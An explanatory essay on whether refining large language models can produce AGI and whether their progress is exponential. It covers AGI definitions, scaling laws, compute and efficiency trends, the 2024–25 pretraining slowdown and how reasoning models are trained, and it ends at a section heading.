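# Whether refining large language models leads to AGI, and whether to expect exponential improvement

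## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and then, with further training, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build AGI, and LLMs are central to their efforts.

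Many researchers think that refining LLMs is neither guaranteed nor likely to produce AGI, and that nobody should project recent gains forward as exponential growth, meaning growth by the same factor in each equal period. Others reply that the trends have continued past every point where critics predicted they would stop, and remain the best guide to the next few years. Some of this dispute is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using "refining", "AGI" and "likely" in different senses.

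### How developers build an LLM

An LLM is a neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

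Developers rarely publish their full training recipe, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of this corpus is synthetic, and the team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The team then trained the model more briefly, with the same objective, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. During this stage, they added records of AI agents at work and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

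The result is good at continuing a text and unreliable at doing what a user asks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard remedy in three steps:

- Developers train the model further on examples of good responses to instructions.
- People compare several of its responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the LLM towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

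OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, was trained further after pretraining. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had only been pretrained.

Human preferences are slow to collect, but software can score tasks with a checkable result, such as a program with tests or a mathematical proof. The model makes an attempt, the checker passes or fails it, and training adjusts the parameters to make passing attempts more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction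 following combined with abstaining when appropriate. It then merged their parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, and repaired the remaining weaknesses with another round of training on demonstrations.

Finally, developers put software around the model. A program passes the model's output to a search engine or a computer's command line, feeds the result back as text, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. An LLM in such a loop is an agent. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a variant in which the model also trains on the results that come back. The model then learns to predict how its environment will react to its actions, so "predicting text" can now include predicting what a computer will do next. The experimenters worried that learning to predict long, noisy results, such as file dumps and error logs, might use up capacity that the model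 needs for choosing its own actions.

### What refining can include

Refinement means any improvement that keeps the LLM at the core: more computing power and data, better training methods, more thinking time, tools, memory, or teams of agents. Critics often object to something narrower. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." If "just" limits the claim to bigger networks and more text, many people who are optimistic about LLMs could agree, because no leading developer relies on text prediction alone any more. LeCun favours systems that learn an abstract model of how the world works.

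At the other end of the range, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. Denying that refinement in this sense will lead to AGI is a much bolder claim, because it has to cover every arrangement of training, tools, memory and cooperation that anyone might build around an LLM, including those nobody has tried.

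A model that kept learning after training would be hard to classify as either a refined LLM or a new breakthrough. An LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and although it can look up information and use it, doing so does not change them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, told Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet worked out how to make a model keep learning in use. If a laboratory now did so by letting an LLM's parameters change as it works, optimists would call the result a refined LLM, and critics would call it the missing breakthrough they had always said was necessary. The definition above sides with the optimists as long as the LLM remains the core, but the boundary is not sharp, and much of the public argument is about cases close to it. Hassabis said that the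 only debate left, as he saw it, was whether large foundation models (the broader class to which LLMs belong) would be "a key component or the only component" of an AGI.

### Definitions of AGI

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and one of the people who brought the term AGI into use, distinguishes between "minimal AGI", "full AGI" and superintelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. To qualify as minimal AGI under Legg's proposed test, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to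 its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. A model that wins mathematics prizes but fails at something most adults do easily would not pass.

Hassabis requires AGI to do everything human minds can do. In the Davos interview he asked for a system that could come up with a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and that also had physical skill. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis answered that individual people have done these things, so the human brain must be capable of them. That is a fair reply, although no single person would meet his standard, since nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once. Later in 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test", which would give a system only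 what physicists knew in 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity. Definitions vary even within Google. Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The DeepMind Institute, which Legg and Hassabis direct with James Manyika, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

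OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on how the system thinks. However, it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages paid for them. It is also unclear how much manual work counts, and excluding it would make the definition considerably easier to meet.

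Another approach, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' test batteries for people to score models from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Models from 2024 and 2025 had a jagged profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as high proficiency in fields that depend on knowledge, but critical deficits in basic faculties such as storing long-term memories. The 2025 definition requires parity across the whole profile, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

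Because of these differences, people reach different conclusions about the same model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Legg disagreed with both men and, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), did not think that current models met even OpenAI's own economic definition.

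In another exchange, in July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had already passed AGI in the common-sense meaning of the term, and LeCun called the "G" nonsense. Each remark has a serious argument behind it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, has argued since 2023 that AGI is already here, because generality is separate from level of ability. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that the set of things one can ask an LLM to do is open-ended. On this view, the first LLMs were general even though they were not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. LeCun objects that human intelligence seems general only to humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, therefore rejects AGI as a goal and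 argues for specialised systems. When LeCun made the same objection on an earlier podcast, Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported.

Wilson and LeCun could agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about AGI. The claim that refining LLMs will not produce AGI is already false as Wilson uses the term. LeCun thinks AGI is a badly chosen target, although his prediction about "human-level AI" shows that he has some standard in mind too. The claim is worth testing against the definitions that current systems have not clearly met: Legg's minimal AGI, the economic definition, and Hassabis's full range.

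### Whether and how fast

The claim combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether refining an LLM can produce AGI, which depends on what such a system can learn and represent. The second is how fast LLMs are improving and whether that pace will continue, which depends on trends in computing power, data, methods and funding.

"Not guaranteed" and "not likely" are also different claims about whether refinement will lead to AGI. "Not guaranteed" means only that the probability is below 100%, so a critic can defend it by naming one plausible obstacle that nobody has yet overcome, such as continual learning. "Not likely" means that the probability is below 50%, so a critic has to argue that the obstacle is real and that refinement probably won't remove it. It is easy to move between the two claims, as Hassabis has done. At Davos he said that, if pushed, he would side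 with those who think AGI needs one or two more big innovations, which comes close to "not likely". In another interview, which Transformer quotes, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, which supports "not guaranteed" but not "not likely". A missing idea also need not mean a long wait, because somebody could find it next year.

Whether improvement is exponential depends on what is measured. A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 later reached 91.8%, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) treats as effectively the top of the scale. Scores flattened there because of the exam's limit. Measures without a built-in maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, avoid this problem, but early results make it hard to tell exponential growth from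 an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off.

For example, suppose two quantities start at 1 with almost the same initial doubling time. One grows exponentially and equals 2<sup>t</sup> after t doubling periods. The other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, given by the standard logistic formula 100 × 2<sup>t</sup> / (99 + 2<sup>t</sup>). The last column shows the same S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

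| Doubling periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 204 |

After three periods, the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by about 6%. With measurement errors of 10% either way, which would be good for AI evaluation, nobody could tell them apart. After five periods they differ by a quarter, and after eight the exponential is three and a half times as high. An observer at period three could therefore fit an exponential very well and still learn almost nothing about period eight.

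The example also shows that a sceptic can't conclude much from the fact that all physical exponential growth eventually ends. A ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by only about 3.3 doublings, and the early data contain hardly any information about where the ceiling is. Someone who predicts a slowdown by a certain date needs an independent reason to expect a ceiling at that level, such as a limit on data or electricity.

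If AGI is at 50 on the same scale, the exponential reaches it after 5.6 doubling periods and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches it after 6.6, so levelling off only delays AGI by one doubling period. If AGI is at 150, that S-curve never reaches it. Wilson and Agüera y Arcas think we have already passed the AGI threshold. On their view, LLMs would have led to AGI even if progress stopped tomorrow.

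Conversely, if AGI requires an ability that the scale does not measure, the score can double indefinitely without bringing AGI any closer. Hassabis's remarks at Davos were close to this view. He saw plenty of room for improvement in existing techniques but still suspected that something was missing.

One can also answer no to both questions. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls further scaling "forlorn" and lists six problems that basic research must solve first: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The post's assertion that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six is hard to reconcile with agents that now carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision. Even if that assertion were true, the six problems would mainly affect whether LLMs can become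 AGI, since a model that cannot learn from video can still get better very quickly at writing software.

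## What scaling laws say about more computing power

The oldest quantitative case for expecting LLMs to keep improving is based on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that estimates a model's prediction error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power, or compute, used to train it. Developers can usually afford a very large training run only once, so they first train many small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to plan the large run.

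Researchers call the prediction error the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers record this probability for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

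### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted three formulas. Each one applies when the other inputs are plentiful:

- L(N) = (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>
- L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>
- L(C) = (C<sub>c</sub> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and token positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the training compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations each). The third formula assumes that the developer uses this compute as efficiently as possible. N<sub>c</sub>, D<sub>c</sub> and C<sub>c</sub> are fitted constants: about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> parameters, 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens and 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup>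 petaflop-days. They change with how a developer splits text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls.

Loss falls slowly as compute increases. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
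|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 3.8 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any model Kaplan and colleagues trained. It corresponds to about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the scale of a large training run in 2026.

Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing inputs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, under the 2020 formula, the loss would fall by nearly 8% a year and halve in about eight and a half years. If a developer added a fixed amount of compute each year instead of multiplying it, the gains would shrink towards zero. The formula fits both the sceptics' description of diminishing returns and the optimists' description of a reliable trend. The two groups disagree about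 how long developers can keep multiplying compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. More compute can shrink only the last two terms, so under this formula halving the total loss may be impossible however much compute is used.

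The two teams also disagreed about how to spend a larger budget. For ten times the compute, the 2020 team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the difference to the schedule for shrinking parameter adjustments during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for all its models, which made short runs seem less effective than they could be. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, with a lead of over seven percentage points on the MMLU exam.

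So the field had spent two years building models that were too large for their data, following a formula that closely fitted the experiments it was based on. The revised formula is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the confidence intervals around the fitted constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope differs from one experimental setting to another.

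### From prediction error to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. The loss is an average over trillions of tokens, so a small drop could come from slightly better guesses at common phrases or from a new ability to follow an argument.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers, and accuracy then rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters, even though the loss fell smoothly as the models got larger.

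*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p<sup>10</sup>. As p rises from 50% to 80%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, and when p reaches 95%, the score is 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore appears on a graph as a long flat stretch followed by a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, most of the leap disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

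This reply shows that a sudden jump in a score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden change inside the model. It helps forecasters less than one might expect. Someone who wants a working program cares about the all-or-nothing score, because a program with one wrong token often fails, and a smoother metric helps only with tasks that somebody has already thought to test. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers and included OpenAI's own figures. Six years after the first formulas, Pachocki, who has some of the best data in the world, can predict a model's loss but not which abilities will come with it. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes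 "common limits" for training, but*).

Loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now the chief science officer of Anthropic. Responding to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures next to a measure of ability. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks and whose units have no outside meaning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives these values:

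| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily with RL to work through problems in writing before answering, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to that training. A scaling law for pretraining could not have predicted that part of the gain.

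### "AI scaling myths" and what followed

In June 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI scaling myths*, a well-known argument against extending these trends to AGI. They concluded that "there's virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that people had misread the scaling laws, that developers showed signs of having reached the limit of high-quality training data, and that the industry faced strong pressure to make models smaller.

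The essay was right about the misreading. A scaling law predicts loss, and the table above shows that loss can be a poor guide to ability. But this weak link can lead people to expect too much or too little progress, and since 2024 it has mostly led them to expect too little. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. That was two months before the essay appeared. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Anyone who expected slower progress because of the essay would have been wrong almost immediately.

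The premise about data has a more mixed record. Developers did run short of fresh text, which was one reason they turned to RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss then began to drop faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluation group METR, estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

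Any limit developers had reached in 2024 was not permanent, but the new slope is a poor basis for projection. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the accumulated improvements then arrived together. If that is right, much of the drop in loss is a one-off. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Both companies plotted loss against dates, whereas Raschka would like it plotted against training compute. Without that graph, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the exponents of 2020 or 2022 still hold, or whether better methods have shifted the whole curve down.

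One experiment suggests how developers got around the shortage. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Filtering and selection had done more than new architectures, so the number of tokens available is a poor measure of how much a model can still learn from text. However, these models used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about a ten-millionth of what a frontier model uses. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less at large scale, and leave open whether synthetic text can take over once there is little left to filter.

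Narayanan and Kapoor correctly described the pressure to shrink models, but it comes from the cost of using models and is little evidence of what they can do. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, so it is often cheaper overall to train a smaller model on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount. Small models became much better as a result, but large ones remain in use. The strongest model in Anthropic's current range, Fable 5.2, is also built on the largest pretrained base.

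The essay's conclusion remains unrefuted mainly because nobody has tested it. Developers began using other methods alongside scaling, which is some evidence that they thought scaling alone was a poor investment, but hardly evidence about refinement in the broad sense.

### Growth in compute and in efficiency

"Compute" can refer to several different quantities, which are growing at different rates. The fivefold annual growth mentioned earlier is for training frontier language models, and Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it lists was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

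Chip supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *largest data center compute*, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown a little over threefold a year.

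Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe. It measures how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability because of better methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, compares models of equal ability from different years, and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would make "effective compute" grow thirtyfold a year, with efficiency accounting for slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of progress higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%. Both figures are rough, partly because few companies publish what they spend on a training run.

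Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founders who led the 2020 paper, did the most to make compute the standard predictor of progress, and they now regard it as a poor one. In the December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that recent gains in capabilities have come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

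The statement is narrower than some reactions to it suggest. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same LessWrong thread, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The figure also covers only single training runs. Developers spend compute on experiments and synthetic data too, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

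### Forecasts from compute alone

A forecaster in 2025 who multiplied Grok 4's training compute by five would have predicted that a leading model in 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth of that, and some of them still advanced the frontier. A forecaster who correctly guessed how little compute Anthropic would use, but assumed that the same compute would produce the same ability as in 2025, would have predicted far weaker models than those released.

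The compute needed for any given ability is falling several-fold a year, and nobody knows how much AGI requires, so a graph of training compute cannot be used to date AGI. A shortage of chips or electricity would not necessarily stop progress either, because more than half of the recent growth may have come from other sources. Falling compute requirements also complicate laws that define frontier models by compute, since models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Anthropic has proposed lowering it tenfold.

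Forecasts should still include compute, because efficiency gains depend on it. Researchers find better methods by running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments with the same labour speeds up software progress by about 37%. Some improvements also save much compute only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example: a design that uses only part of the network for each token might save 10% of the compute at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and cut the compute needed to a quarter at 10<sup>25</sup>. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss some of these gains. But AI systems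 now do part of the algorithmic research, which could speed up efficiency gains.

Training compute probably cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long, because chips and money are limited. The world's total AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so the largest training run would need nearly twice the share of the world's AI chips each year. If it used 1% of them now, the largest run four years later would need about 14%, while customers and experiments competed for the same chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year (summarised on its *AI data centers* page). After that, they would have to borrow, raise equity or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace, so further growth depends on AI revenue or on investors' willingness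 to fund it.

A slowdown in compute growth would have a smaller effect than one might expect from the headline numbers. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving sixfold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would then take about ten months instead of eight. If the slowdown also cut efficiency gains to fourfold a year, each tenfold increase would take a year.

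## The pretraining slowdown of 2024–25 and the turn to reasoning models

Pretraining gains already slowed once, in 2024 and 2025, and we can now check what people predicted then. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion was better with language but did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* recounts that OpenAI employees told reporters Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but it then gained less than they expected from the rest.

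Some commentators generalized from this one model to the whole field. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, wrote that "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". This prediction covers every way of improving LLMs, but the reports behind it were about pretraining.

### What GPT-4.5 could and couldn't do

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it was clearly better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems, at least three times as many as GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 87%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and o3-mini 61%.

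GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster".

GPT-4.5 was a better model than GPT-4o but a poor investment. The larger run lowered the pretraining loss, as scaling laws predict, but RL had raised ability more, and OpenAI was already selling o1. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its flagship models improved only through further training of that model. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o and o3 are consistent with this.

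### Peak data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the best-known explanation for the slowdown in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but the internet doesn't, and "we've achieved peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that pretraining as people knew it would end. He listed agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time of use, as in o1, as possible successors, although people often quote the talk as a prediction that AI progress would stop.

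The most careful estimate of the supply of text, a 2024 study led by Pablo Villalobos at Epoch AI, put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality. It projected that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B* (Voss, 2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date, but that year is nearer the middle of the study's range.

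Running out in this sense means that one training run uses the whole stock of text. The next model could still be better, because developers can train on good text several times, filter it more carefully or generate more. Voss warns that synthetic text risks "model collapse", in which errors accumulate as models learn from other models' output. The K2 Team's largely synthetic corpus suggests that some developers think they can manage the risk. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year of the study's projected range.

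### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI has never published the full recipe for o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own for the R1 models in January 2025, and the central step is simple enough to follow with numbers:

1. The model writes several separate solutions to one problem, say eight, each with its working.
2. A program checks the final answers. Suppose that two are right. Those two solutions earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the average is 0.25.
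3. The training algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here. Each right solution ends up with +1.73 and each wrong one with −0.58.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that every token in the right solutions becomes slightly more likely, and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to those numbers.
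5. The cycle repeats with other problems.

If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others. This is one reason to think of pretraining and RL as complements. A stronger base model will occasionally solve harder problems, and RL can then make those successes common.

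The program checks only the answer, so the training doesn't specify how the model should think. Even so, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to this kind of RL, began to write much longer solutions and recheck its steps as training went on. Its score on the AIME rose from 16% to 71%.

Longer solutions help because an LLM does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A hard problem may need more than that, and a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps. It can also catch mistakes. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets all 20 right in only 36% of attempts. If it rechecks its work and fixes half of its errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time, and the whole solution is right in 60% of attempts.

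When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported an AIME score of 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also published two graphs, one for more RL and one for more thinking time. In each, the score rose by a roughly constant number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. These scores are now out of date, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The two graphs still matter because a well-known argument about the method's limits depends on their slopes.

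### Toby Ord's cost argument

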